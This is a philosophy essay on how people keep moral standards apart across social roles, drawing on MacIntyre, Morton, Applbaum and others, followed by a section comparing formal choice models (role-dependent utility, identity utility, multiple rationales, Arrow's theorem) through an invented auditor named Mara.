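Step 3 is probably too strong. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre claims that people in heroic societies like those in Homer's poems could not step back from their roles. Sophie Grace Chappell disputes this in a chapter of Barber's *The Ethics of Social Roles* (2023). Her counterexample is Achilles, the greatest Greek warrior in the *Iliad*, who spends much of the poem refusing to fight. The roles in his society were at least as fixed as J's.

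In the same volume, Jing Iris Hu discusses Confucian women, who left their families when they married and had to take on new roles among their husbands' relatives. Hu argues that they expected this upheaval and so learned to rely more on virtues than on roles for moral guidance. If she is right, people can learn to think beyond their roles by moving between them, which is nearly the opposite of what MacIntyre would predict.

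The business ethicist Matthew Sinnicks questions step 4. He argues that MacIntyre overstates how far people accept the prevailing definitions of success, and so can't see how well the communities he values can survive the pressures of modern corporations. MacIntyre's own example of the executives supports this criticism. As citizens, they could already take lower consumption seriously, so they had a standard for judging company policy. They needed to bring that standard into the meeting and have colleagues who would listen.

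Step 6 faces a different difficulty, because people often fail to connect two things they know even when they aren't refusing to. Egan's friend, who went upstairs during a power cut to turn on the computer, wasn't avoiding an unwelcome thought. MacIntyre could reply that a moment's lapse differs from a habit that lasts for years. But J formed his habit when the trains carried pig-iron and cattle, and it was harmless then. It is easier to blame him for keeping the habit when the country was at war and the cargo might be anything, because higher stakes make it less plausible that someone simply never thought to ask.

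### Managers behind their roles

Rozuel (2011), in *The Moral Threat of Compartmentalization*, applies this argument to managers who say they acted only as representatives of their firm. She argues that a role is a social construction and can't bear responsibility, but the person who fills it can. She draws on the philosophers Albert Flores and Deborah Johnson, who point out that people choose to take their jobs, can resign from them, and usually benefit from what the organisation achieves.

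Rozuel goes further than MacIntyre in arguing that a divided person can't plead ignorance, because part of that person did know. MacIntyre allows that the ignorance may be real but holds the person responsible for it anyway. His version is more useful because it also applies to people who have succeeded in keeping themselves ignorant.

Rozuel interviewed 25 managers in France and Britain in 2006 and 2007. One of them, whom she calls Amy, was a senior account manager at a direct marketing company. One of the company's clients lent money at very high interest to people with poor credit histories. Amy considered this "hardly moral" and said she would probably refuse to work on the account. But she then talked herself out of this objection, saying that she never saw the effects on the borrowers and that they ought to work harder and stop spending more than they had. In Rozuel's view, Amy's businesslike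 persona had overridden her compassion.

That may be so, but Amy described her harsher opinions as part of who she was, and the interview doesn't show that she would judge the lender differently at home. She may have had mixed feelings about people who borrow. Her remark about not seeing the effects is more revealing, because a bank clerk who met the borrowers every week would have the same kind of role but find it harder to dismiss them.

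Dennis Gioia, whom Rozuel discusses, is a clearer case. Gioia joined the Ford Motor Company as a critical young graduate who hoped to change business from the inside, and became responsible for recalls of faulty vehicles. Pictures of a burnt-out Pinto distressed him so much that he called a meeting about whether to recall the model. He and his colleagues then assessed the car by their usual criteria and failed to recognise the problem. Gioia later explained that he had followed a script, a mental routine for sorting many cases quickly, which left no room for emotion. He did bring his ordinary reaction to work, but nobody could take it into account under the criteria used at the meeting.

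Another of Rozuel's managers, Vincent, had to dismiss members of his team. He preferred to tell people on a Monday, so that they could come back and talk to him on Tuesday instead of worrying alone over a weekend. He would delay the news to avoid spoiling a birthday or wedding anniversary, and he thought it nasty that a former employer had laid off 20 people on the last day before Christmas. Rozuel presents him as a manager who doesn't compartmentalize, but Vincent says that before such a conversation he takes time to push his concern for the person out of his mind, so that he can do what he has to do. He therefore does compartmentalize, for perhaps half an hour, though his concern still determines when he does it and how he behaves.

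### A defence of chameleons

In *Virtuous Chameleons*, another chapter of Barber's collection, Luke Brunning defends compartmentalization as a perfectly good way to manage several roles. MacIntyre had used the chameleon as an image of the divided self, which adapts to its surroundings and counts its adaptability as a virtue. Brunning replies to the objections that compartmentalization prevents practical reflection, conflicts with integrity or alienates people from what they do. He argues that keeping roles apart is itself a valuable practical activity.

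Brunning thinks that clear boundaries let people act on virtues in the form each role calls for. Honesty, for example, requires Mara to record every discrepancy she finds as an auditor, but doing the same with her relatives' stories at a christening would make her less pleasant company without making her more honest. Brunning also thinks that boundaries should be flexible, because people can become so immersed in a role that others suffer. Vincent, for instance, might break down or give false hope if he thought about an employee's mortgage throughout the conversation, but if he never thought about it, he might be inconsiderate enough to hold the conversation on Christmas Eve.

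Brunning and MacIntyre disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mean different things by "compartmentalization." For Brunning, people compartmentalize when their actions and mindsets change with their roles. MacIntyre's compartmentalized people also have nowhere to examine those changes. Adjusting the boundary between two roles sometimes requires considering both together, so Brunning's chameleon must have this ability, which MacIntyre's divided self lacks.

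They could still disagree about how long that ability lasts. Someone who is very good at keeping her home life out of her work may gradually forget that she can let it in. J also had clear boundaries, and nobody around him had reason to complain about them.

### Julia at the law firm

Switching is harder to manage when two communities disagree about how to live and one of them controls a person's prospects. In *Cultural Code-Switching* (2014), the philosopher Jennifer Morton discusses a hypothetical lawyer, Julia, who grew up in a poor neighbourhood, in a Latino family that put obligations to relatives first. She won a scholarship, went to law school and joined a prestigious firm, where people get ahead by being competitive and putting their careers first.

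Morton argues that to value her extended family, Julia must be disposed to put their needs ahead of her own achievements fairly often. The firm rewards a disposition to put her own achievements first. If that becomes her habit everywhere, her attachment to her family will weaken, even if she says otherwise.

This is what happens if Julia integrates the two sets of values into one. She weighs her family against her career, and her career gradually wins. In the end she goes to the firm's luncheon instead of looking after her sick cousin's children. Her values are coherent, but her family has lost much of its hold on her. Code-switching, or changing her conduct and perhaps her values as she moves between communities, seems to offer a way of keeping both. Morton distinguishes three versions of it:

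| Model | What Julia does at the firm | Morton's worry |
|---|---|---|
| Pretence | Acts as if her career came first, without believing that it does | Her family can still hold her actions against her |
| Compartmentalization | Sincerely puts her career first there, and her family first at home | She never judges one outlook by the other |
| Subsumption | Acts competitively for the sake of a project that her own values support | The balance is delicate and easy to lose |

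Pretending to hold a role's values fails because the pretence still has consequences. If Julia keeps telling her cousin that she is only pretending to put work first, but keeps not turning up, her cousin can reasonably doubt that she cares. Julia may have good reasons to keep up the pretence for her job, but they won't outweigh every claim her family makes on her.

When Julia compartmentalizes, she sincerely believes at the firm that her career matters most and at home that her family does. Morton objects that the demands of the labour market shape her outlook at work, and that she avoids criticizing it by the values she holds at home. If the firm asked for something worse next year, she would have no basis at work for refusing. Morton thinks this is especially dangerous for schoolchildren, who could lose their moral bearings before they have fully formed them.

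Subsumption avoids this because Julia has one overall perspective from which she decides when to switch. Suppose that budget cuts are falling hardest on the already poor schools where she grew up, and she wants enough influence to stop them. She then has her own reason to compete for promotion, and a reason to stop at some point. She might, for instance, refuse to advise a political candidate whose record shows no regard for her old neighbourhood. Morton warns that repeated performances can change the performer, so Julia may forget why she began. She also still faces the conflict between her family and her career, since she has to decide what to do about her cousin's children.

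Morton has two objections to compartmentalization, and they don't always apply together. First, Julia takes on values because employers reward them. This objection would no longer apply if she came to love the law for its own sake, and Morton accepts that some people with two cultures are fortunate enough to endorse values that employers also reward. Second, Julia keeps her outlooks separate, and this objection would still apply however much she loved her work.

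Subsumption also has a weakness that Morton mentions only briefly. If Julia's overall perspective comes from home, she can use it to criticise the firm, but she may have no way to criticise home. Morton suggests that a liberal education could filter out unjust demands from a family's culture, such as those that demean women. Julia might also learn from the firm. After seeing lawyers declare their conflicts of interest, she could tell an uncle on the neighbourhood council not to vote on his own building permit. Her overall perspective should therefore be open to correction from both roles.

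### Belonging to two worlds

Some people have good reason not to give one community's outlook priority over the others. The philosopher María Lugones wrote in 1987 that she was playful among some people and not at all playful among others. She described this as travelling between "worlds", becoming a different person in each while remembering who she was in the other. She didn't regard either person as her real self and the other as a mask.

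In a later essay, *Hispaneando y lesbiando*, Lugones wrote about being both Latina and a lesbian. Many Latinos condemned lesbians, and the mostly white lesbian groups she knew had little place for her culture. If she had subordinated one outlook to the other, she would have had to accept the dominant one's judgment of people and ways of life she loved. Keeping both let her see what was wrong with each. MacIntyre thinks a person needs a standpoint outside her roles, but Lugones seems to have managed by viewing each community from the standpoint of the other.

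The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun used Lugones's case in *Standing for Something* (1995). As Morton reports, Calhoun argued that integrity need not require people to resolve inconsistencies in their values, since they sometimes have good reason not to. She treats integrity as a social virtue. People with integrity stand by their best judgment in front of others who are also working out what is worth doing. They think their judgment should matter to them, so they don't hide it or give it up for convenience. Lugones can do this without a single ranking of her commitments, by telling Latinos and lesbians that each group is wrong about the other.

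On Calhoun's account, being strict with the baker and trusting her brother doesn't show that Mara lacks integrity, because she would explain the difference to either of them. She does lack integrity when she tells her supervisor that impartiality always comes first and her brother that loyalty does, if she is telling each man what he wants to hear. This account seems right, and its judgment of her integrity doesn't depend on how far apart her ratings of the two values are.

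Calhoun's account is less successful with J, who was willing to stand up for his way of life in public. Calhoun could answer that J was defending other people's judgment and had never formed his own. But that answer doesn't cover a convinced fanatic, who forms his own judgment and announces it to everyone. A person can have integrity in Calhoun's sense and still be badly wrong, so it can't be all we want from someone with several roles. We also shouldn't demand it regardless of the consequences. A gay man who says nothing about his private life to a hostile employer is protecting himself, and he may still be standing up for his view elsewhere.

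*Inconsistency in Ethics* (2020) makes a broader case for leaving some conflicts open. It grants that consistent moral beliefs help people to be clear and responsible, but argues that philosophers tend to remove inconsistencies too early. Inconsistency can be a sign that someone is responding to different needs and concerns, and it helps moral understanding adapt when conditions change. Suppose Mara's congregation has always trusted its treasurer without asking for accounts, and then grows from forty members to four hundred. If Mara had long ago applied the same standard of trust everywhere, she might see no problem. Because she has kept a different standard for the office, she can suggest an annual audit, provided she notices that the office standard is now relevant to the congregation.

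### Disunity that a person has examined

In *Moral Disjunction and Role Coadunation in Business and the Professions*, Mota and Morrison use "moral disjunction" for a clash between a role's demands and the personal morality of the person in it. Their example is the rigging of LIBOR, a reference interest rate meant to reflect what banks paid to borrow from one another. Banks misreported their borrowing rates to profit from other trades. The trader Tom Hayes told investigators that this was just part of his job. Some of those involved were devoted to their families or active in their communities, and one volunteered at a retirement home.

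Mota and Morrison think that people can resolve such clashes by examining their roles and fitting them together, which they call role coadunation. To do this well, a person must be competent in each role, understand its effects, know what virtue would look like in it, and see how it fits with the rest of her life. They allow for "appropriate narrative disunity", so someone may be combative in court and gentle at home if she has thought about why each is fitting.

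This position draws on both sides. Like MacIntyre, Mota and Morrison want people to examine their roles with others. They recommend communities that interpret what a role is for and that include people who don't hold it. Including outsiders matters in the LIBOR case because traders who asked only other traders would have heard that everybody did it, while a borrower whose mortgage rate depended on LIBOR might have answered differently.

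Their conditions also explain where J went wrong more precisely than a demand that he show the same character in every role. He was competent and met his society's idea of a virtuous official, but he knew nothing of his role's effects on the world, so he couldn't ask how it fitted with being a father. By the same conditions, Mara does fairly well at the office but less well as a member of her congregation, since she hasn't asked how its preference for private settlement affects people outside it.

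Reasonable outsiders may misunderstand a job, and an employee may find that nothing she can change will make her role acceptable. Esade's *Professional Identity and Personal Identity* lists three typical responses to a firm whose values differ from one's own: accepting its values, leaving, or speaking up. Speaking up best preserves integrity when change is possible, but otherwise a person who examines her role honestly may have to give it up.

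### Whether a role can permit a wrong

So far we have assumed that a role's demands are subject to some wider morality. Many professionals deny this, at least in part. *Virtuous Leadership and The Separatist Thesis* (von Eschenbach, 2023) discusses the thesis that professionals have rights and duties that may be "even contrary to" those found elsewhere in society. If the thesis is true, J may have been wrong only to work for that railway, and not in how he did his job.

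The philosopher Arthur Applbaum tested such claims in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) using the career of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Louis XVI appointed Sanson, who beheaded him in 1793. During the Terror, Sanson executed members of one defeated faction after another with the same professional detachment. Applbaum imagined Sanson defending himself with arguments much like those a modern lawyer might give for defending a guilty client.

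Sanson could argue that a state with a death penalty needs somebody to carry it out, and that a clumsier man would cause more pain. He could add that judges decide who is guilty, and that nobody should want an executioner who spares the people he likes. These are serious arguments, and if we accept capital punishment under fair courts, they may justify him in doing what would be murder for anyone else.

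But these reasons justify Sanson only while they remain true. From June 1794, defendants before the Revolutionary Tribunal had no lawyers, and the judges could only acquit them or sentence them to death. Sanson could have learned this from a newspaper, and he could no longer say that a fair procedure had settled the question of guilt. His duties had not changed, and he could carry them out just as skilfully, but he had lost his main reason for thinking they were permissible.

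Applbaum concluded that institutions ordinarily can't create moral permission to do wrong merely by writing it into a role. Giving an act a professional name doesn't make its ordinary description false. When Sanson carried out a death sentence, he also killed a man. Similarly, a boxer who lands a scoring blow also hits someone in the face. We allow this because his opponent agreed to the fight, and we wouldn't if the opponent had been forced into the ring, even under the same rules.

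Applbaum made a similar point about a doctor whom an insurance company had hired as an expert. The doctor examined the victim of a car accident, found a life-threatening condition, and didn't tell the man, because he was not the doctor's patient. Applbaum suggested that if doctors generally gave up their duty to the sick in this way, we could say that they were no longer practising medicine and call them "schmoctors". Schmoctors would break none of the rules of their role, but whether anyone should take on that role is a separate question.

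Roles can still change what a person may do, because they change her circumstances. Mara may read a baker's bank statements, though his neighbours may not, because the public has given her office that power for a purpose and he can appeal against its decisions. Erin Taylor argues in Barber's collection that many role obligations bind people by default because they rest on ordinary moral duties, but that they can fail to bind in particular cases. On this view, the same morality covers every role, but we need to know the reasons for a role's rules and notice when those reasons no longer apply.

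Sometimes the role itself gives a person grounds for criticism. Stephanie Collins argues in the same volume that an organisation's version of a role may be a poor example of its underlying type, and that the role then gives its holder a duty to challenge that version. If Mara's whole office took wine from firms, she could object as an auditor, since auditors exist to check firms impartially. This is often the easiest criticism to make, because colleagues already accept the standard behind it. It wouldn't have helped Sanson much, because the underlying purpose of an executioner is to execute people, so he needed some other standard to judge when to stop.

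Professional secrecy is harder to judge, because the reason for the rule applies even in terrible cases. Clients, including guilty ones, need to trust their lawyers, and they will confide less if lawyers choose which secrets to keep. In 1982, two Chicago lawyers learned that their client Andrew Wilson had committed a murder for which another man, Alton Logan, was facing trial. They kept the secret until Wilson died, by which time Logan had spent 26 years in prison. The lawyers felt the conflict acutely, so they can't be accused of J's indifference. Yet it is hard to believe that protecting clients' trust justified leaving an innocent man in prison for so long. Massachusetts lets lawyers reveal a confidence to prevent a wrongful imprisonment, which suggests that legal practice can survive an exception.

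Mara has a milder version of this problem when the colleague who took over her brother's audit asks her about her brother's cash sales. A sister has some claim to stay silent. Germany allows people to refuse to testify against their siblings, because it is cruel to force a choice between the law and one's family. Mara could say that she would rather not answer questions about him, which would leave her colleague free to find out. But the same reason would not justify saying that her brother's books are in order, because a lie from a trusted auditor would probably end the inquiry.

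### When separation does harm

Mara reaches that answer by letting each role limit the other. She declines to give evidence because she is a sister, but she also refuses to mislead anyone because she is an auditor. She doesn't need to rank impartiality and loyalty permanently, and she can keep them separate again when the audit is over.

Separation between roles is harmless as long as a person can apply the standards of one role in another when it matters, and harmful when she can't or won't. How much her values differ between roles is a poor guide to whether the separation is harmful. An examiner who ignores a competitor's arrogance is setting a standard aside, but he would stop to help if the competitor collapsed. Vincent puts his sympathy aside for half an hour but can still draw on it when he needs to. J may have had ordinary values at home and at work, and might have scored low on any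 measure of the difference between them.

People lose this ability most easily when they have no need to use it. Someone who can't remember the last time a thought from home changed what she did at work has some reason to worry, even if every day there has gone well. Other people also affect whether she can use it, as Gioia found when he raised his alarm about the Pinto at a meeting where no one had a way to weigh it. As a father, J had the standard he needed, but to use it he would have had to ask who was on the trains.

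## Formal models of a person with several sets of values

We can't tell from Mara's behavior in each role how she decides when several roles apply to the same file. Economists and choice theorists model people like her in several ways. The models differ in which choices count as mistakes and in whether they yield a decision when her roles disagree.

Suppose Mara already knows that her brother has hidden income. She can report him (R), hand the file to a colleague without comment (H), or settle the matter privately through the elders (S). She ranks these options differently in each role:

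| Role | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | R | H | S |
| Sister | H | S | R |
| Congregation member | S | R | H |

As an auditor, she would rather report what she knows than leave a colleague to find it. As a sister, she doesn't want to accuse him herself, and she would rather have a stranger read his books than have the elders discuss them. As a member of her congregation, she wants a private settlement, but if the matter has to reach the tax office, she thinks a fellow member should report it openly.

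In the formulas below, x and y are options and r is a role.

| Representation | Formula | What counts as error | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking with random error | Choose the x with the highest u(x) + ε | Every departure from the ranking | A steady difference between roles |
| A ranking for each role | Choose the x with the highest u(x, r) | Departures from the active role's ranking | What to do when two roles are active |
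| Identity as part of utility | U(own acts, others' acts, identity) | Nothing, since breaking a norm is a cost | A change of mind about one decision when only the active role changes |
| Several rankings | Choose an x that is best on at least one ranking | Choices that are best on no ranking | Which ranking applies when |
| An incomplete ranking | x is above y only if u(x, r) > u(y, r) in every role | Choosing y when x is available and every role ranks x higher | An answer when roles disagree |

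### One ranking with random error

In the simplest model, Mara has one ranking and departs from it only by chance. Each option x has a fixed utility, u(x), plus a random error, ε, that varies from one occasion to the next, perhaps because she is tired or in a hurry. She picks the option with the highest total. If R has a higher utility than S, she usually chooses R, and the larger the gap, the more often she does.

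This model can misdescribe someone whose choices depend on their role. Suppose Mara faces many similar cases, half at work and half at home. She chooses R over S nine times in ten at work and one time in ten at home. Overall she chooses R half the time, so the model implies that she is indifferent, although she clearly prefers R at work and S at home.

Sometimes we can tell error from a change of ranking without knowing which role was active. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) compares the patterns that can arise when people find options hard to compare with those that can arise from a mixture of different rankings. Some patterns need the first explanation, some need the second, and some need both. These invented figures for Mara give one pattern of each kind:

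| R over H | H over S | S over R | Total | One ranking with error? | Several rankings without error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45% | 225% | Yes | No |
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 200% | No | Yes |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 225% | No | No |

If Mara has one ranking, she should choose the higher-ranked option in a pair at least half the time. The percentages for choosing R over H, H over S, and S over R therefore can't all be above 50, because no single ranking can contain all three preferences. If she has several rankings and never makes mistakes, the three percentages can't add up to more than 200, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three comparisons.

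Mara would produce the row of 67s if each of her roles were active a third of the time and she made no errors. She would produce the row of 75s if the roles were split the same way but she made errors within each. She would have to choose her best option over her second, and her second over her worst, 90 per cent of the time, but her best over her worst only 55 per cent of the time. The last figure is odd, but a person might find two very different options harder to compare than two similar ones.

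### A ranking for each role

The second model adds the role, r, to the utility function, so u(x) becomes u(x, r). As an auditor Mara gives option R the highest utility, as a sister she gives it the lowest, and neither ranking is an error.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, developed a general version of this model. They write a person's choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of available options and f is a "frame", meaning something observable that affects the choice, such as the order of names on a ballot. In one class of cases, each frame triggers its own ranking and the person picks the best option by that ranking. If we treat Mara's active role as the frame, she belongs to this class:

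c({R, H, S}, auditor) = R

c({R, H, S}, sister) = H

c({R, H, S}, congregation member) = S

However, Salant and Rubinstein reserve the word "frame" for things that are irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. In their example, a matchmaker would choose different husbands for different women, but the woman isn't a frame, because she affects which match is good. If being an auditor gives Mara a good reason to treat her brother's file differently, her role isn't a frame either. The formula would be the same, but calling her role a frame would assume that her choices differ between roles only because of psychological effects.

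Salant and Rubinstein also show how much information an observer loses by ignoring the frame. If we record only which options Mara chooses in at least one role, our record will contain both options from every pair and all three from the full set, so we will learn nothing about her from it. In another of their examples, a person picks his favourite option in a good mood and his least favourite in a bad one. He never picks the middle option when all three are available, but he sometimes picks it from each pair that contains it. His two moods explain this pattern, but no single ranking can, even one that leaves some pairs unranked.

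To use the utility function u(x, r), we have to know which role r is active. When an auditor receives her brother's file and thinks of herself as both auditor and sister, the model gives two answers and no way to choose between them. Comparing the sizes of the utilities doesn't help, because the model doesn't put the two roles' utilities on a common scale.

### Identity as part of utility

The economists Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, kept a single utility function and put identity inside it. For a person j, they write:

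Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

Iⱼ = Iⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ; cⱼ, eⱼ, P)

Here aⱼ is what the person does, a₋ⱼ is what other people do, and Iⱼ is her identity or self-image. Her self-image depends on those actions, on the social categories she assigns herself and others to (cⱼ), on her own characteristics (eⱼ), and on prescriptions (P), which describe how people in each category should look and behave. A person can belong to several categories, such as "woman" and "professional". She follows prescriptions mainly to maintain her view of herself, whereas in much of economics people follow norms to avoid punishment.

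Akerlof and Kranton illustrate a clash of prescriptions with Jennifer Pierce's research on American trial lawyers, whose firms expected them to be aggressive in ways they regarded as masculine. One female partner told Pierce that to become a lawyer she had "squeezed the female part of me into a box". In the model, she loses utility because conduct that suits a lawyer doesn't suit her idea of a woman.

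Akerlof and Kranton don't specify how such losses combine. In the simplest version, they add up. Here are some invented losses for Mara:

| Option | Loss as auditor | Loss as sister | Loss as congregation member | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| S | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |

If nothing else matters to her, Mara hands over the file. She still loses 4 as a member of her congregation, so the model, unlike a plain ranking of R, H and S, allows for her to feel bad about what she did even though it was her best option.

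Other people's actions can also affect Mara's identity. Akerlof and Kranton surveyed people about a female carpenter whom a male coworker baited and teased, and 84 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that he did so because he felt less masculine. Mara might feel that her congregation meant less if two of its members sued each other, even though she had no part in the case.

Prescriptions can vary with the situation, so in the model Mara can be strict with a baker and generous to her brother. But as long as her categories, the prescriptions and the sizes of her losses stay the same, she will rank H first, R second and S last for this file whether she is at her desk or at her mother's house. Her ranking could change between the two places only if we made the losses depend on which role is salient, and that would bring back u(x, r).

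*Akerlof and Kranton on Identity in Economics* (2004) criticises treating identity as an argument in the utility function. One concern is that this makes Mara's roles look like things she buys, each at a price. That may fairly describe her choir membership, but being a sister also affects what she counts as a loss.

### Several rankings in one person

The fourth model allows a person several rankings but doesn't attach them to roles or situations. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) say that a set of rankings explains a person's choices if each option she picks is the best one available on at least one ranking. They look for the smallest such set. If one ranking is enough, the person is rational in the usual economic sense. The more rankings she needs, the less informative the explanation is.

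Suppose we watch Mara choose without knowing which role she is in. She picks R over H, H over S and S over R, and when all three are available she picks H. No single ranking explains these choices, but two do:

| Available options | Mara's choice | Ranking on which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| R and H | R | S, R, H |
| H and S | H | H, R, S |
| S and R | S | S, R, H |
| R, H and S | H | H, R, S |

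She has the ranking S, R, H as a member of her congregation, but she doesn't have H, R, S in any of her roles. Two other rankings would explain the same four choices: R, H, S, which she has as an auditor, and H, S, R, which she has as a sister. So we can't tell which pair is hers by counting rankings, and one of the smallest explanations includes a ranking she doesn't have.

Kalai and colleagues proved that for N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough. Their proof starts with any option b that the person does not choose when everything is available. Each of the other N − 1 options gets its own ranking, with that option first and b second. If she chooses something other than b, her choice is first on its own ranking. If she chooses b, at least one option must be missing, and b is the best available option on the ranking that has the missing option first. With three options, two rankings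 can therefore explain any choices Mara might make.

N − 1 is the maximum number of rankings needed for N options. Kalai and colleagues also showed that as N grows, the share of all possible choice patterns that need this maximum approaches 100 per cent. Real people don't choose at random, so they may still need far fewer. If a person's choices among twenty options needed only two rankings, that would be an unusually orderly pattern and some evidence for the model.

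### What all the roles agree on

The last model keeps only the comparisons that are the same in every role. It places x above y if Mara ranks x above y as an auditor, as a sister and as a member of her congregation. If her ranking of the two differs between roles, the model leaves them unranked. Salant and Rubinstein use a relation of this kind, in which x is above y if the person chooses x over y in every frame.

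Comparing Mara's options two at a time gives these results:

| Pair | Auditor | Sister | Congregation member | Majority | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R or H | R | H | R | R | None |
| H or S | H | H | S | H | None |
| S or R | R | S | S | S | None |

Her roles don't agree on any pair of these three options, so the incomplete ranking gives her no guidance about them. The ranking would be more useful if she were also tempted to falsify the file. She presumably ranks that last in every role, so the incomplete ranking would place it below R, H and S.

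Leaving a pair unranked is different from being indifferent. If Mara were indifferent between R and H, any small advantage of one, such as an unusually kind colleague to take the file, would make her prefer it. But as an auditor she would probably still prefer to report her brother herself, so the pair would stay unranked. *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* goes further and argues that a person may quite plausibly strictly prefer both x to y and y to x.

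Any single role can block a comparison, so adding roles can only make the model less informative. The model also can't distinguish standards that Mara endorses from habits she falls into. Salant and Rubinstein found the same problem with a shopper who considers only the first few products he notices and buys the best of them. If we rank one product above another only when he chooses it over the other no matter how many products he considers, the ranking depends as much on the order in which he notices products as on his preferences.

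### Voting among the roles

Mara could get more answers by counting each role as one vote. By majority vote, R beats H, H beats S, and S beats R. But these results form a cycle, so whichever option she chooses, she would prefer another in two of her three roles.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785. It is especially troublesome for someone who considers her options two at a time. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* that deliberative bodies usually work this way, comparing one pair after another. If Mara compares R with H first, R wins and then loses to S. If she starts with H and S, she ends up with R, and if she starts with S and R, she ends up with H. The order of her comparisons would decide what happens to her brother.

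Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions for combining several people's rankings into one. We can restate them for Mara's roles:

1. The procedure works for any rankings the roles might have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
3. If every role prefers x to y, so does the combined ranking.
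4. No single role always gets its way.
5. How the combined ranking orders x and y depends only on how the roles order x and y.

If there are at least three options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Arrow was writing about societies, but the mathematics also applies when all the rankings belong to one person. *Preference Aggregation*, for example, uses the same formal framework for social choice and for decisions with several criteria, and includes a new version of Arrow's result.

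The theorem may be less of a problem for one person than for a society, because she has better reasons to relax some of its conditions. Condition 1 requires a procedure that works for every possible combination of rankings, but Mara needs one only for the combinations that her roles are likely to produce. Suppose that as a member of her congregation she ranked the options S, H, R, because she thought it worse to accuse a fellow member than to let an outsider do it. Then H would not come last in any of her roles. H would beat both R and S, S would beat R, and there would be no circle. Majority voting works for any three strict rankings of three options if at least one option never comes last.

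Arrow's framework also uses only the order of the options, not how strongly anyone prefers one to another. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. This objection is weaker for Mara's roles, because she can ask herself whether betraying her brother would bother her more than bending a rule at work. Her answer may be rough and may change with her mood, but it is still meaningful.

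### May's experiment

The mathematician Kenneth May tested whether individuals choose in circles. In the experiment behind May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners two at a time. May designed the partners so that their order differed by criterion:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
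| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

The pattern is the same as Mara's, with criteria in place of roles. Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. May explained this cycle by supposing that they chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

The percentage alone is poor evidence for May's explanation, because someone who tossed a coin for each pair would choose in a circle a quarter of the time (two of the eight possible patterns are circles). The direction is much more convincing, since all 17 students who chose in a circle went round the way that counting criteria predicts. If they had been tossing coins, each direction would have been equally likely, and the chance of all 17 matching the prediction would have been about 1 in 131,000. May didn't let students say they were indifferent, which may have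 forced some to pick a partner when they had no preference, but that doesn't explain why they all went round in the same direction.

Other experiments found that circular choices were mostly errors. In 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose reported that 74 students had judged which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, then repeated the task two months later. They produced 341 circles the first time, but fewer than 10 per cent of these recurred. Later researchers gave hundreds of people a set of gambles that Amos Tversky had used in 1969 to demonstrate circular choices, and very few people repeated a circle.

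However, Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of three lotteries in which the first would usually give a better prize than the second, the second a better prize than the third, and the third a better prize than the first. For some of these sets, people's most common pattern of choice was a circle, even after the researchers allowed for explanations that combined a consistent ranking with chance. Stable circles therefore seem to be rare for ordinary options but fairly easy to produce with options designed for the purpose. The experiments didn't measure how often a person's roles produce such a set.

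### Rules for when roles meet

If Mara doesn't want to choose by majority, she can let one role take priority, give the roles weights, allow one role a veto, or rank the roles themselves. These rules often give the same result, so an example with three options isn't enough to tell them apart. Suppose she can also warn her brother and let him correct his tax return himself (W). To keep things simple, we can leave out the congregation:

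- As an auditor, she ranks the options R, H, W, S.
- As a sister, she ranks them W, H, S, R.

Suppose also that some offices forbid their staff to report relatives directly, which removes R. Her choices would then be:

| Rule | All four options available | R not available |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's ranking takes priority | R | H |
| The sister's ranking takes priority | W | W |
| Follow the auditor unless the result is intolerable to the sister, then follow the sister | W | H |
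| The sister vetoes R, and the auditor chooses from the rest | H | H |
| Add points from both roles, with the auditor's counting 1.5 times | H | H |

Priority is the easiest rule to follow, and it always gives an answer if the leading role has a strict ranking. But when the auditor's ranking takes priority, Mara ignores her brother's interests entirely, even if the choice matters little to the public and a great deal to him.

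The rule with a limit adapts an example from Kalai and colleagues, in which a person acts as morally as possible until the sacrifice becomes too great, and then does whatever is best for himself. When Mara can report her brother, she should do so by her standards as an auditor. She can't bear to, so she starts to think entirely as a sister and warns him. When reporting isn't possible, her best option as an auditor is to hand over the file, which she can live with as a sister, so she does that. Removing the option to report, which she was not going to choose anyway, therefore changes her choice from warning him to handing over the file. This violates the ordinary condition of consistent choice, as does the behavior of a polite guest who takes an apple only when another remains, although Mara's behavior is easy to understand.

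A veto has a less dramatic effect, because Mara still uses her ranking as an auditor to choose among the remaining options. *Choice by Rejection* (2021) models a person who uses one ranking to eliminate the worst of the available options and a second ranking to choose from the rest. Mara might do this by first ruling out the option that would hurt her brother most, then choosing from the others as an auditor. But if only two options are available, eliminating the worst leaves just one, so her ranking as a sister fully determines the choice. A veto on specific acts avoids this, because Mara could find both options tolerable as a sister and then choose between them as an auditor.

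Weights allow a large concern in one role to outweigh a small one in another:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + w₃u₃(x)

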